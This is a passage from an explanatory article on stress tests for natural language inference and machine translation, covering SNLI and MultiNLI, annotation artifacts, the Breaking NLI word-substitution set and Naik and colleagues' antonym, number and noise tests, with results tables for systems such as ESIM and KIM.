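# Lexical-inference and noise stress tests for natural language inference and machine translation

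## What is a stress test, and why is an ordinary test score not enough?

In language processing, a stress test is a test set that varies one property of the input and leaves everything else alone. Researchers run it alongside the ordinary benchmark to see whether a system that does well on average also copes with that property. Much of this work concerns machine translation and natural language inference (NLI), in which a system judges whether one sentence follows from another. Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018) swapped single words in NLI items in *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, and around the same time Belinkov and Bisk put spelling errors into sentences for translation. Systems with high benchmark scores failed on both kinds of input, which people find easy.

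### The inference task and its two training sets

An NLI item is a pair of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. Given the premise, the right label is entailment if the hypothesis must be true, contradiction if it must be false, and neutral if it could be either. The pairs below come from the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) introduced in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*.

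| Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A soccer game with multiple males playing. | Some men are playing a sport. | entailment |
| A black race car starts up in front of a crowd of people. | A man is driving down a lonely road. | contradiction |
| An older and younger man smiling. | Two men are smiling and laughing at the cats playing on the floor. | neutral |

SNLI has 570,152 such pairs. About 2,500 workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk saw photo captions without the photos and wrote three new captions for each: one definitely true of the scene, one that might be true, and one definitely false. For roughly a tenth of the pairs, four more workers each added a label. At least three of the five labels agreed in 98% of those cases, and all five agreed in 58%.

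SNLI labels sentence pairs on the assumption that both sentences describe the same event, and this convention matters for nearly everything that follows. Under it, "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean"; if there could have been two boats, the pair would be neutral. Bowman and colleagues point out that without this assumption, only sweeping universal statements would ever contradict each other. But the assumption also means that a sentence about Ruth Bader Ginsburg's appointment to the Supreme Court contradicts a sentence about somebody's sandwich. SNLI keeps such odd cases rare by using photo captions, so that the premise and the hypothesis describe a single scene.

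Glockner and colleagues pair "The man is holding a saxophone" with "The man is holding an electric guitar". The correct label is contradiction, although a man could hold both. Older entailment datasets did not make the assumption behind this label and would have called the pair neutral. "Neutral" is a defensible reading of the English, but it counts as an error here because the training data makes that assumption, and a system trained on half a million pairs has had ample opportunity to learn it.

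Captions are short and concrete. They seldom involve time, belief or possibility, and by 2017 the best systems were within a few points of human accuracy on them. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) therefore introduced MultiNLI, a set of 433,000 pairs whose premises come from ten genres, including fiction, telephone calls, travel guides, government documents and the 9/11 Commission's report. Workers again wrote three hypotheses for each premise. The training data and the "matched" test set cover the same five genres, and the "mismatched" test set covers the other five. ESIM, a recurrent network that aligns the words of the two sentences, was among the strongest systems of the time. It scored 86.7% on SNLI but only about 72% on MultiNLI.

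### Translation, its scores and its input

A neural translation system is a single network trained on sentences paired with their translations. It converts the source sentence into vectors, then produces the translation one piece at a time, based on the source and the pieces it has already produced. In the years just before 2018, these systems were replacing phrase-based ones, which assembled a translation from a large table of phrase pairs.

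Most of the experiments of that period report BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 that compares the output with a human reference translation. For each length *n* from one to four words, BLEU takes *p*ₙ, the share of the output's *n*-word sequences that also occur in the reference, and combines the four:

BLEU = 100 × BP × (*p*₁ · *p*₂ · *p*₃ · *p*₄)^(1/4)

BP is a penalty that drops below 1 when the output is shorter than the reference. The formula doesn't account for meaning, so a good synonym lowers the score as much as a wrong word. COMET (2020) is a neural network trained on human ratings of translations. It takes the source sentence, the output and usually a reference, and predicts the rating a person would give, so it can give a high score to a paraphrase that shares few words with the reference. Because the source is an input, a misspelt source sentence can change the score even if the output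 stays the same, unless the evaluators supply the clean version.

How much a spelling error hurts a system depends partly on how the system splits up text. A word-level system has a fixed vocabulary. If "clock" is misspelled as "colck", which isn't in that vocabulary, the system receives a generic "unknown word" symbol that doesn't identify the word. Subword tokenisation splits text into frequent character sequences, so the system receives "colck" in pieces, though probably not pieces that represented a clock in training. A character-level system receives all the letters of "clock" in the wrong order, but its input sequences are several times longer.

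### What a held-out score can hide

Researchers usually test a trained system on a held-out set, which is collected along with the training data but not used in training. Bowman and colleagues set aside 10,000 pairs of SNLI for this and made sure that no caption appeared in both the training and test sets, so a system cannot succeed by memorising premises. By this measure, the task looked nearly solved in 2018. Glockner and colleagues reported that ESIM scored 87.9% on this test and put human performance at 87.7%.

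The weakness of an ordinary test set is that it is collected along with the training data. The same pool of workers, following the same instructions, wrote the hypotheses in both. If their habits make some surface cue predict the label in the training data, the cue predicts it about as well in the test data, and a system that has learned this shortcut gets full credit for using it. Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro (2020), in *Beyond Leaderboards*, a survey of 69 papers on the subject, conclude that test data drawn from the same distribution as the training data are unsuitable for revealing such failures.

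The cues are strong enough to be a practical problem, as a test without the premise shows. "The man is sleeping" cannot be judged entailed or contradicted without a premise, so a classifier that receives only hypotheses should do no better than always picking the most frequent label, which is right about a third of the time.

*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta et al., 2018) trained fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that counts words and two-word sequences, on hypotheses alone. In parallel, *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky et al., 2018) did the same with a recurrent network.

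| Accuracy without the premise (%) | Most frequent label | fastText | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3 | 67.0 | 69.0 |
| MultiNLI, matched | about 35 | 53.9 | 55.5 |
| MultiNLI, mismatched | about 35 | 52.3 | 55.2 |

(The recurrent network's MultiNLI figures are for the development sets.) Two thirds of SNLI can be solved without doing the task. As the last row shows, the shortcut works nearly as well on MultiNLI's mismatched set, which tests systems on genres absent from their training data, because changing the premises does little to change how workers write hypotheses. ESIM's similar scores on the matched (72.3%) and mismatched (72.1%) sets may therefore not reflect robust generalisation.

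Poliak and colleagues tested a hypothesis-only network on ten datasets, and it beat the most-frequent-label baseline on six. On one of those six, which a program had converted from a different annotation task, the network scored 86.6%, compared with the best published result of 80.6%. It did no better than the baseline on the other four. Such shortcuts are therefore common but not inevitable, and the gains were largest where people had been asked to write the hypotheses.

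Gururangan and colleagues call these cues annotation artifacts and trace them to workers' ways of saving effort. To write something certainly true, a worker makes the premise vaguer, changing a dog to an animal or a beach to "outdoors". To write something that might be true, a worker adds a purpose, a cause or an adjective like "tall" or "sad". The quickest ways to write something false are to use a negation ("nobody", "no") or to name an incompatible activity such as "sleeping", which rules out most things people do in photographs. Length is also a cue, since neutral hypotheses tend to be long and entailed ones short. The instructions may be partly responsible. SNLI's sample answer for "Two dogs are running through a field" was "There are animals outdoors", which contains two of the words that came to mark entailment.

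Hypothesis-only results show that a shortcut exists, but not whether full systems use it. To test that, Gururangan and colleagues split each test set into Easy pairs, which fastText classified correctly without the premise, and Hard pairs, which it got wrong. ESIM, retrained on SNLI, scored 92.6% on the Easy pairs and 71.3% on the Hard ones. On matched MultiNLI, it scored 86.2% and 59.3%. A system that used only fastText's cues would score zero on the Hard pairs, so ESIM does use the premise. It also relies on the cues, but the drop in score overstates how much, because some Hard pairs are probably inherently difficult, and the paper gives no human score for them. Deleting the Easy pairs from the training data would not solve the problem, because "animal" really is a broader term for "dog", and a system trained without such examples may never learn that.

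Using language models to write the data has made the problem worse. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, gave SNLI's original instructions to three language models instead of workers. A hypothesis-only classifier built on BERT, a pretrained language model, reached 72% on the human-written hypotheses, 86% on Mistral's, 91% on Llama-2's and 96% on GPT-4's. The phrase "swimming in a pool" appeared in more than 10,000 of GPT-4's contradictions. Yet the two researchers agreed with 94% of the labels they checked in GPT-4's set. Checking labels doesn't catch a shortcut, because every item can be labelled correctly even when the wording of the hypotheses predicts the label across the dataset.

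### How a stress test works

In engineering, a stress test pushes a system beyond its normal operating capacity to find where it breaks. Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) brought the idea to NLI in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*. The test builder takes an existing sentence, makes one kind of change by rule, and works out the right answer from the rule. For example, "I love the Cinderella story" becomes "I hate the Cinderella story", and since "love" and "hate" are antonyms, the label must be contradiction. The two sentences differ only in the word being tested. Nobody has to compose a hypothesis, so workers' writing habits don't affect the test.

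The rules used to build test items sometimes produce faulty ones. Naik and colleagues give the conversational sentence "They can change the tone of people's voice yes", where changing "yes" to "no" does not create a contradiction. Test builders therefore have people check a sample or all of the items to make sure the labels are correct and the sentences are still English.

The last step is to compare the system's stress test score with its score on the ordinary test and with people's scores on both. A score of 60% on a stress test means very little alone. If people do equally well on the two tests and the system drops by twenty points, the altered property is the likely cause. The ordinary test is still necessary because a stress test covers so little. Glockner and colleagues say that their single-word set should not serve as a main benchmark, since contradictions dominate it.

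Stress tests can measure knowledge or invariance, and a system can do well on one while failing the other. A knowledge test checks whether the system responds correctly to a change that affects meaning. For example, replacing "saxophone" with "electric guitar" tests whether the system treats them as different instruments. An invariance test checks whether the output stays the same after a change that should not matter, such as misspelling "the", which should not affect an entailment label or a French translation. In Naik and colleagues' scheme, the "competence" tests (antonyms and numbers) measure knowledge, while the "distraction" tests (irrelevant added phrases) and the "noise" test (spelling errors) measure invariance.

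The two kinds of test detect opposite faults, which Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, call overstability and oversensitivity. An overstable system gives the same answer although the meaning has changed, while an oversensitive one changes its answer although the meaning has not. A system that ignored its input would pass every invariance test, so both kinds of test are needed, and claims of "robustness" based on invariance alone deserve caution.

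### Forerunners

Testing one phenomenon at a time is older than the neural systems. *Using the Framework* (Cooper, Crouch and colleagues, 1996), from the FraCaS project, set out inference problems grouped by linguistic phenomenon. The machine-readable version, Stanford NLP Group's *The FraCaS Textual Inference Problem Set*, has 346 problems, each with one or more premises and a question. MacCartney and Manning reported the first results of any system in 2007, more than a decade after the problems were published.

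The more direct model for the work of 2018 was Jia and Liang's experiment on reading comprehension, where a system answers questions about a paragraph from Wikipedia. They added a sentence to the end of the paragraph that resembled the question but did not answer it. One system correctly named John Elway as the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, but changed its answer to Jeff Dean when the added sentence mentioned a Jeff Dean and Champ Bowl XXXIV. Across sixteen published systems, the average F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, fell from 75% to 36% when the most damaging of several candidate sentences was used for each system. When the sentence was chosen at random from the same pool, human readers lost only 3.4 points, while the four systems that Jia and Liang studied most closely still lost around thirty. The experiment also shows that the two faults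 do not correspond neatly to the two kinds of test. It is a test of invariance in form, because the right answer stays the same, but it exposes overstability, because the systems treated a sentence about another man and another game as though it answered the question.

In translation, Isabelle, Cherry and Foster (2017), in *A Challenge Set Approach to Evaluating Machine Translation*, wrote 108 short English sentences, each containing one structure that French handles differently. For example, "John misses Mary" must become "Mary manque à John", with the two names swapped. Three bilingual judges answered a yes-or-no question about whether each output handled the structure correctly, ignoring all other mistakes. Every system tested got the "misses" construction wrong. The comparison with BLEU makes the case for such sets. A neural system beat the better of two phrase-based systems by only 0.4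 BLEU points, but it handled 53% of the challenge sentences correctly, compared with 32%. The two phrase-based systems differed by 2.3 BLEU points but by only one percentage point on the challenge set. A sequel, *A Challenge Set for French --> English Machine Translation* (2018), repeats that the method supplements BLEU and held-out scores rather than replacing them. It needed new sentences because the difficulties depend on the direction of translation. For example, the choice between "savoir" and "connaître" for "know" arises only when translating into French.

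Neither design could be used unchanged for NLI. An extra sentence can change the relation between a premise and a hypothesis, and Naik and colleagues wanted more items than anyone would write by hand. Both they and Glockner's group used programs to generate thousands of items, but the quality of those items depended on how well a rule or dictionary captured a word's meaning in its sentence.

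## How does changing one word break entailment models?

Glockner and colleagues built Breaking NLI, a test set of 8,193 sentence pairs in which the hypothesis repeats the premise with one word or short phrase replaced. People find these pairs easier than SNLI's own, but ESIM, the recurrent network that had matched human accuracy on SNLI, dropped from 87.9% on SNLI to 65.6% on Breaking NLI. It caught nearly every contradiction between two colours but missed nearly every one between two planets. The test set is seriously flawed because nearly nine in ten of its pairs are contradictions. A program that always answered "contradiction" would have beaten every system the team tested.

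### Building the items

An example from Glockner and colleagues' conference talk illustrates the procedure. The premise, "A man starts his day in India", comes from SNLI's training data, as do all the premises, so the systems had already been trained on it. A program replaces "India" with another country from a list, one of several word lists that the team compiled from websites for people learning English. This gives the hypothesis "A man starts his day in Malaysia".

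Replacing words blindly produces some nonsense. For example, replacing "Jordan" with "Syria" turns "Michael Jordan" into "Michael Syria". The team therefore discarded any sentence in which the replacement created a two-word sequence that occurred fewer than ten times in Wikipedia.

Three crowd workers then answered three yes/no questions about each remaining pair:

1. Do the sentences describe the same event?
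2. Does the hypothesis add new information to the premise?
3. Is the hypothesis incorrect or ungrammatical?

If any worker answered "yes" to question 3, the pair was removed. For the remaining pairs, "no" to question 1 meant contradiction. If the answer to question 1 was "yes", the pair was neutral when the answer to question 2 indicated new information and entailment when it did not. The label was decided by majority vote. A man cannot start the same day in both India and Malaysia, so that pair is a contradiction. Workers did not need to know what "entailment" means, and question 1 incorporates SNLI's convention that both sentences describe the same scene.

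To get contradictions, the team swapped in antonyms or co-hyponyms (mutually exclusive members of the same class, such as two countries or two colours). To get entailments, they used synonyms and hypernyms (broader terms). The few neutral pairs were a by-product. For example, "A couple drinking wine" does not entail "A couple drinking champagne", because champagne is only one kind of wine.

Every replacement word had to occur in SNLI's training data and in the pretrained word vectors that the systems use. Otherwise, a system could fail to distinguish Malaysia from India simply because "Malaysia" was missing from its training data. With this rule, both words and the surrounding sentence appear in the training data, so the main remaining source of error is the relation between the two words. Some replacement words are still rare, however. "Portugal" occurs in one training example and "man"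 in 248,051, while the median word occurs in about 150.

Glockner and colleagues estimate human accuracy at 94.1%, compared with 87.7% on SNLI. One of their figures seems to point the other way. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement between annotators, is 0.61 on the new set and 0.67 on SNLI. But kappa only counts agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (*P* − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

Here *P* is the observed agreement and *P*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. SNLI's three labels are about equally common, so *P*ₑ is about 0.33, and a kappa of 0.67 means two workers agreed about 78% of the time. On the new set, 87% of the labels are contradictions, which raises *P*ₑ to about 0.78. A kappa of 0.61 therefore means about 91% agreement, which fits the higher estimate of human accuracy.

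Zgreabăn, Deoskar and Abzianidze (2025), whose *MERGE* is a later test based on word replacement, criticise the set for favouring plausible sentences over varied vocabulary. The criticism is fair, because much of the set draws on short closed lists (colours, rooms, drinks, planets). A score on it is therefore little evidence of how well a model handles verbs or abstract nouns outside the antonym and synonym categories.

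### The systems

All the neural systems start from GloVe vectors, lists of numbers that represent words. They are computed from a large body of text so that words used in similar contexts get similar numbers. The three main systems differ in how they compare the sentences.

The Residual-Stacked-Encoder uses several recurrent layers to turn each sentence into a single vector, and a classifier compares the two vectors without matching individual words. Decomposable Attention works mainly by matching words. It aligns each word of the premise with similar words in the hypothesis, compares the aligned words, and adds up the results. ESIM also aligns words, but it first passes each sentence through recurrent layers so that each word's vector reflects its context. More recurrent layers then combine the comparisons. Decomposable Attention keeps the GloVe vectors fixed during training, while the other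 two models adjust them.

The fourth system, KIM, adds dictionary knowledge to ESIM. Chen, Ling and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Enhanced with External Knowledge*, took this knowledge from WordNet, a hand-built database that groups English words into sets of synonyms and links the sets by relations such as "is a kind of". For every pair of words, one from each sentence, KIM looks up five numbers.

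| Feature | Value | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Synonymy | 1 if the words are synonyms | felicitous, good: 1 |
| Antonymy | 1 if the words are antonyms | wet, dry: 1 |
| Hypernymy | 1 − *n*/8 if the second word is *n* steps above the first | dog, canid: 0.875; dog, carnivore: 0.75 |
| Hyponymy | the same in the other direction | canid, dog: 0.875 |
| Co-hyponymy | 1 if the words share a hypernym but are not synonyms | dog, wolf: 1 |

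In every other case the value is 0. The five numbers form a vector *r*ᵢⱼ for word *i* of the premise and word *j* of the hypothesis. KIM uses it first in the alignment. ESIM scores a possible match between two words by the product of their context vectors, *a*ᵢ · *b*ⱼ, and KIM adds a bonus λ whenever WordNet lists any relation between them:

*e*ᵢⱼ = *a*ᵢ · *b*ⱼ + λ · 1(*r*ᵢⱼ ≠ 0)

A softmax function turns these scores into weights αᵢⱼ that add up to 1 for each word of the premise. When KIM compares the aligned words, it also receives the weighted sum Σⱼ αᵢⱼ*r*ᵢⱼ, which encodes how they are related. It can learn from the training data that co-hyponyms usually signal a contradiction, and apply this to pairs that aren't in that data. Finally, the WordNet features influence how much weight each word gets in the overall decision.

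Chen and colleagues tested these three additions separately and together. When trained on 0.8% of SNLI's training data, about 4,000 pairs, ESIM scored 62.4% on SNLI's test set without the additions and 72.6% with all three. With the full training data, only the addition to the comparison step brought a significant gain.

Glockner and colleagues also wrote an untrained baseline that uses only the WordNet relation between the original word and its replacement. It predicts entailment if the two are synonyms or the replacement is a broader term, neutral if the replacement is a narrower term, and contradiction if they are antonyms or share an ancestor within two steps. A pair with no listed relation counts as wrong. The baseline has no score on SNLI because it requires a known word substitution, and SNLI workers wrote the hypotheses freely.

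### What the systems scored

| Accuracy (%) | SNLI test set | Breaking NLI | Breaking NLI, after adding MultiNLI to the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 84.7 | 51.9 | 65.8 |
| Residual-Stacked-Encoder | 86.0 | 62.2 | 68.2 |
| ESIM | 87.9 | 65.6 | 74.9 |
| KIM | 88.6 | 83.5 | – |
| WordNet rules | – | 85.8 | – |
| People (estimate) | 87.7 | 94.1 | – |

The three ordinary networks score within about three points of each other on SNLI, but on the new set their scores spread over fourteen points, and all are far below human scores.

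KIM's results help explain why nobody had noticed the problem. Adding WordNet to ESIM, as KIM does, raised its score by less than a point on SNLI but by 18 points on Breaking NLI. KIM could therefore use the knowledge, but SNLI's test set rarely required it.

The results for KIM and the WordNet baseline show little more than that the items are solvable with WordNet. Glockner and colleagues presented them in their talk as a "sanity check" of exactly that. The team made most of its contradictions by swapping co-hyponyms and antonyms. KIM receives a number for each of those relations, and the WordNet baseline nearly reverses the procedure used to make the items. KIM's results therefore don't show that it understands sentences much better than ESIM.

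Adding MultiNLI's training data improved all three networks by 6 to 14 points. Adding SciTail, a set of 27,026 pairs made from science exam questions, raised ESIM's score by two points but lowered the other two networks' scores by two or three. Glockner and colleagues attribute this to differences between the datasets. One difference that seems especially relevant is that SciTail has only two labels, entailment and neutral, so it contains no contradictions from which a network could learn that two words exclude each other.

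The results by category are more informative than the totals. Talman, Yli-Jyrä and Tiedemann (2018), in *Sentence Embeddings in NLI with Iterative Refinement Encoders*, tested two more SNLI-trained networks on the set. Their own network scored 65.1%. InferSent, an existing sentence encoder that, like the Residual-Stacked-Encoder, doesn't align words, scored 65.6%. ESIM had the same total, but its results by category were quite different.

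| Category (example) | Pairs | Decomposable Attention | ESIM | Residual-Stacked-Encoder | InferSent | KIM | WordNet rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours (red, blue) | 699 | 85.0 | 96.1 | 87.0 | 90.6 | 98.3 | 98.7 |
| Nationalities (Greek, Italian) | 755 | 37.5 | 35.9 | 70.9 | 47.3 | 73.5 | 78.5 |
| Countries (Mexico, Peru) | 613 | 15.2 | 25.4 | 66.2 | 77.2 | 70.8 | 100.0 |
| Ordinals (fifth, 16th) | 663 | 2.1 | 21.0 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 56.6 | 40.7 |
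| Planets (Mars, Venus) | 60 | 31.7 | 3.3 | 21.7 | 75.0 | 5.0 | 100.0 |
| Synonyms (happy, joyful) | 894 | 97.5 | 99.7 | 86.1 | 99.6 | 92.1 | 70.5 |

Nationalities, countries and ordinals make up a quarter of the set but account for about half of ESIM's errors. The 22-point drop is therefore specific to this set, and would have been very different with another mix of categories.

Glockner and colleagues note that the networks do well on categories that are common in SNLI's photo captions, such as colours, and badly on rare ones, such as planets. But rarity cannot be the whole explanation, because InferSent learned from the same captions and got 75% of the planets right (45 of only 60 pairs, compared with ESIM's two). KIM also failed on the planets, although the WordNet baseline got all of them right, and Chen and colleagues don't explain why.

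Country names are a more reliable example. The two systems that rely on aligning words scored 15% and 25% on them, while the Residual-Stacked-Encoder, InferSent and Talman and colleagues' own network scored between 66% and 81%. A plausible reason is that alignment pairs "Mexico" with "Peru", whose vectors are very similar, so these two systems detect little difference between the sentences. Neither paper tests this directly. Every network without a dictionary did badly on ordinals.

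The excellent synonym scores may reflect a shortcut. When only one word differs, the two sentences share nearly all their words, so a system that treats high word overlap as a sign of entailment will get most synonyms right without recognising any of them. Glockner and colleagues suspect the networks did this, since they beat the WordNet rules on synonyms and almost nothing else.

### Similar vectors and unseen pairs

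GloVe vectors are a poor guide to contradiction because words that exclude each other, such as "red" and "blue" or "India" and "Malaysia", tend to appear in the same contexts. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues, 2016) lists the nearest neighbours of some GloVe vectors. The closest words to "east" are "west", "north" and "south". For "British" they are "American" and "Australian", and the neighbours of "expensive" include both "pricey" and "cheaper". A network that starts from these vectors can detect that two words belong to the same topic, but similarity alone doesn't distinguish a synonym from an opposite.

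To see whether this mattered, Glockner and colleagues grouped the contradictions by the cosine similarity of the two words' vectors, *u* · *v* / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖), which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. They chose Decomposable Attention for this analysis because it cannot adjust its vectors.

| Cosine similarity of the two words | Decomposable Attention, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 46.2 |
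| 0.6–0.7 | 42.3 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 37.5 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 29.7 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 20.2 |

The system missed the contradiction more often when the two swapped words had similar vectors. The team chose countries and nationalities that are close geographically or culturally, such as Japan and China or Argentina and Spain, and kept WordNet antonyms only if their vectors were similar enough. These choices keep the sentences natural, but they also fill the set with the pairs that the vectors represent worst. Even in the least similar group, though, the system got fewer than half of the pairs right, so similarity is only part of the problem.

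The other analysis concerns ESIM, which can adjust its word vectors. If SNLI contains many contradictions with "man" in the premise and "woman" in the hypothesis, training can change the vectors so that the model treats that pair as a sign of contradiction. For each contradiction in the test, Glockner and colleagues counted how many training contradictions had the same word in the premise and the same word in the hypothesis.

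| Training contradictions with the pair | 0 | 1–4 | 5–9 | 10–49 | 50–99 | 100 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM, accuracy (%) | 40.2 | 70.6 | 91.4 | 92.1 | 97.5 | 98.5 |

The paper's most important result is that ESIM can learn that two words exclude each other, often from a few examples, but gets most contradictions wrong without any examples.

The trend alone doesn't prove that seeing the pair helps, because pairs that occur often in training consist of common words, and ESIM might simply handle common words better. In *Behavior Analysis of NLI Models*, Sanchez Carmona, Mitchell and Riedel (2018) ran an experiment that largely removes this objection. They took antonyms from SNLI training pairs, such as "sunset" in a premise and "sunrise" in its hypothesis, and put them into otherwise identical sentences ("A soccer game occurring at sunset" and "A soccer game occurring at sunrise").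 Then they swapped the two words. Antonymy is symmetric, so the label remains contradiction.

With the words in their original positions, ESIM scored 95.3% and Decomposable Attention 95.8%. After the swap, both still scored about 93% overall. But on swapped pairs that had appeared in the training data only in the opposite order, ESIM scored 57.5% and Decomposable Attention 50.0%. The sample is small, and a parallel experiment that kept the original SNLI sentences had only 40 items with an unseen order, on which ESIM scored 60.0% and Decomposable Attention 50.0%. Even so, the difference between seen and unseen orders was statistically significant in both experiments.

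Sanchez Carmona and colleagues got different results when they swapped broader and narrower terms, such as "bridge" and "footbridge". The networks did no worse when a pair appeared in an order that was absent from training. The researchers suggest that word vectors carry some information about which terms are broader, so the networks can generalise this relation to new pairs. But swapping the terms can also change the correct label, because "on a footbridge" entails "on a bridge" while the reverse is neutral. When this happened in the original SNLI sentences, ESIM was right only 31.5% of the time. It tended to repeat the label of the original pair, which is the overstability that Jia and Liang had described in reading comprehension.

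Glockner and colleagues call learning from explicit examples a very inefficient way to acquire simple lexical knowledge, and a rough calculation supports them. A list of 200 countries contains 200 × 199 = 39,800 ordered pairs. At five training examples per pair, the level at which ESIM's accuracy passed 90%, the countries alone would need 199,000 contradictions, more than the total of about 190,000 in SNLI. Later researchers added some of the missing training data to test whether its absence fully explains the failure.

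### The label imbalance

The labels of the 8,193 pairs are 7,164 contradictions, 982 entailments and 47 neutrals. The imbalance follows from the method: a list of ten colours yields ninety ordered pairs that contradict each other, while most words have only a few synonyms. A program that ignored its input and always answered "contradiction" would score

7,164 / 8,193 = 87.4%

which is higher than ESIM (65.6%), KIM (83.5%) and the WordNet rules (85.8%), though lower than people (94.1%). On SNLI's test set, the same program would score 33%.

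A high total on Breaking NLI is therefore weak evidence of lexical knowledge. Any change that makes a system answer "contradiction" more readily will raise its score, whether or not the system has learned anything about words. The gain from adding MultiNLI could have come from such a change, because the paper doesn't report how the extra data affected the networks' accuracy on synonyms. The same doubt applies less strongly to KIM's gain. KIM improved on ESIM in 13 of the 14 categories but did worse on synonyms, scoring 92.1% to ESIM's 99.7%.

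The low totals are harder to dismiss. ESIM did much worse than a program that always answers "contradiction", so it regularly gave some other answer where "contradiction" was right. Its accuracy is even lower without the synonym pairs. ESIM got about 5,375 pairs right overall, including about 891 synonym pairs, which leaves about 4,484 correct out of the other 7,299, or 61%.

The table below gives the same calculation for the other systems. The last column shows the results if synonyms and the remaining categories each counted for half. For the constant answer, it assumes that all synonym pairs are entailments.

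| Accuracy (%) | All pairs | Without synonyms | Synonyms | Equal weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "contradiction" | 87.4 | 98 | 0 | 49 |
| WordNet rules | 85.8 | 88 | 70.5 | 79 |
| KIM | 83.5 | 82 | 92.1 | 87 |
| ESIM | 65.6 | 61 | 99.7 | 81 |
| Residual-Stacked-Encoder | 62.2 | 59 | 86.1 | 73 |
| Decomposable Attention | 51.9 | 46 | 97.5 | 72 |

With equal weights, the constant answer falls to last, KIM ranks first, and ESIM narrowly beats the WordNet rules that had beaten it by 20 points. Equal weighting is flawed too, since it gives ESIM a lot of credit for synonyms that it may have got right through word overlap. But the ranking by total score doesn't mean much when a reasonable change of weights reorders the systems this much.

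A general tendency to give or avoid the contradiction label cannot explain the differences between categories. Colours and ordinals both consist almost entirely of contradictions, so such a tendency would affect both alike, yet ESIM scored 96% on one and 21% on the other. Nor can it explain the frequency trend, because every pair in that analysis is a contradiction and accuracy still rises from 40.2% to 98.5%.

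It is unclear whether ESIM succeeds because it has learned that red and blue are different colours or because it predicts "contradiction" whenever the two sentences contain different colour words. To distinguish these explanations, the set would need many pairs such as "scarlet" and "red", where the colour words differ but the premise entails the hypothesis. Sanchez Carmona and colleagues' results support the second explanation. ESIM's accuracy fell from 95% to 40% on otherwise identical sentences when the antonym pair had mostly appeared in training with a label that was wrong for the test sentences.

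Because of the imbalance, Glockner and colleagues advise against training on the set, as well as against treating it as a main benchmark.

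## What do antonyms, numbers, added phrases and typos reveal about entailment models?

Breaking NLI covers one kind of change, while Naik and colleagues built six tests, three for added phrases and one each for antonyms, numbers and typos. They chose these by studying the mistakes of a strong system. All six networks they tested did worse on every test than on ordinary MultiNLI pairs. On antonyms, the best network scored 36% and the worst 6%. Word overlap explains much of the drop, because the networks tended to answer "entailment" when the two sentences shared most of their words and "neutral" when an added phrase made them less alike.

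### From mistakes to tests

The strong system was a sentence encoder by Nie and Bansal, closely related to the Residual-Stacked-Encoder that Glockner's group tested. Naik and colleagues took 200 pairs it had misclassified, 100 each from MultiNLI's matched and mismatched development sets, and sorted them by apparent cause.

| Apparent cause of the error | Matched (%) | Mismatched (%) |
|---|---|---|
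| Word overlap: high overlap taken for entailment, or low overlap for neutral | 29 | 28 |
| Negation: "no" or "not" taken for contradiction | 13 | 12 |
| Antonyms missed | 5 | 4 |
| Numbers or quantifiers | 4 | 4 |
| Premise much longer than hypothesis | 3 | 6 |
| Bad grammar or spelling | 3 | 4 |
| World knowledge needed | 12 | 14 |
| Ambiguous even to people | 6 | 8 |
| Unknown | 26 | 20 |

In one antonym error, the network labelled the premise "'Have her show it,' said Thorn" as entailing the hypothesis "Thorn told her to hide it".

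A person sorting errors by hand can only guess at their causes, and the team had no guess for about a quarter of the errors. The stress tests check these guesses experimentally. The team built tests for the first six rows, which cover a little under 60% of the errors, though for grammar they tested only spelling. They left out world knowledge because it was too hard to test automatically, and ambiguous pairs because it would be unreasonable to expect a system to solve pairs that people find ambiguous.

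Antonyms and numbers are two of the six tests but caused only 8 or 9% of the errors. An average over the six tests would therefore be a poor measure of how often a system fails on ordinary text.

### How the pairs are made

**Antonyms.** A program takes each premise and hypothesis in the development set separately and replaces a noun or adjective with its antonym from WordNet. Because the opposite of "light" can be "dark" or "heavy", the program first identifies the word's sense using the Lesk algorithm, which picks the sense whose dictionary definition shares the most words with the context. The original sentence becomes the premise and the altered one the hypothesis, and the label is always contradiction. For example, "The Joint Venture had justified itself by failure" is paired with "The Joint Venture had justified itself by success". This produces 1,561 matched and 1,734 mismatched pairs.

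Three annotators checked 100 of the pairs. A majority accepted the contradiction label for 86% of them and judged 87% grammatical. Since about one label in seven may be wrong, even a perfect system would probably score closer to 86% than to 100%.

**Numbers.** Few MultiNLI sentences contain quantities, so the premises come from AQuA-RAT, a collection of algebra word problems with worked solutions. The team dropped problems with long solutions or non-numerical answers, split the rest into sentences, and kept those that contained a number and named a person, place or organisation. This left about 2,500 premises. The table applies the rules to a shortened premise, "Tim has 350 pounds of cement".

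| Label | Rule | Resulting hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Change a number and put a true "more than" or "less than" before it | Tim has less than 750 pounds of cement |
| Contradiction | Change a number, or keep it and put "more than" or "less than" before it | Tim has 500 pounds of cement, or Tim has less than 350 pounds of cement |
| Neutral | Swap the two sentences of the entailment pair | Tim has 350 pounds of cement (the premise is now "less than 750 pounds") |

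The rules produced 7,596 pairs, divided equally among the three labels. In a sample of 100, at least two of three annotators agreed with 91% of the labels and considered 98% of the pairs trivial for a person.

**Added phrases.** Three tests add a tautology, a statement that is true in every situation, to each pair in the development set. If *T* is a tautology, then for any premise *p* and hypothesis *h*:

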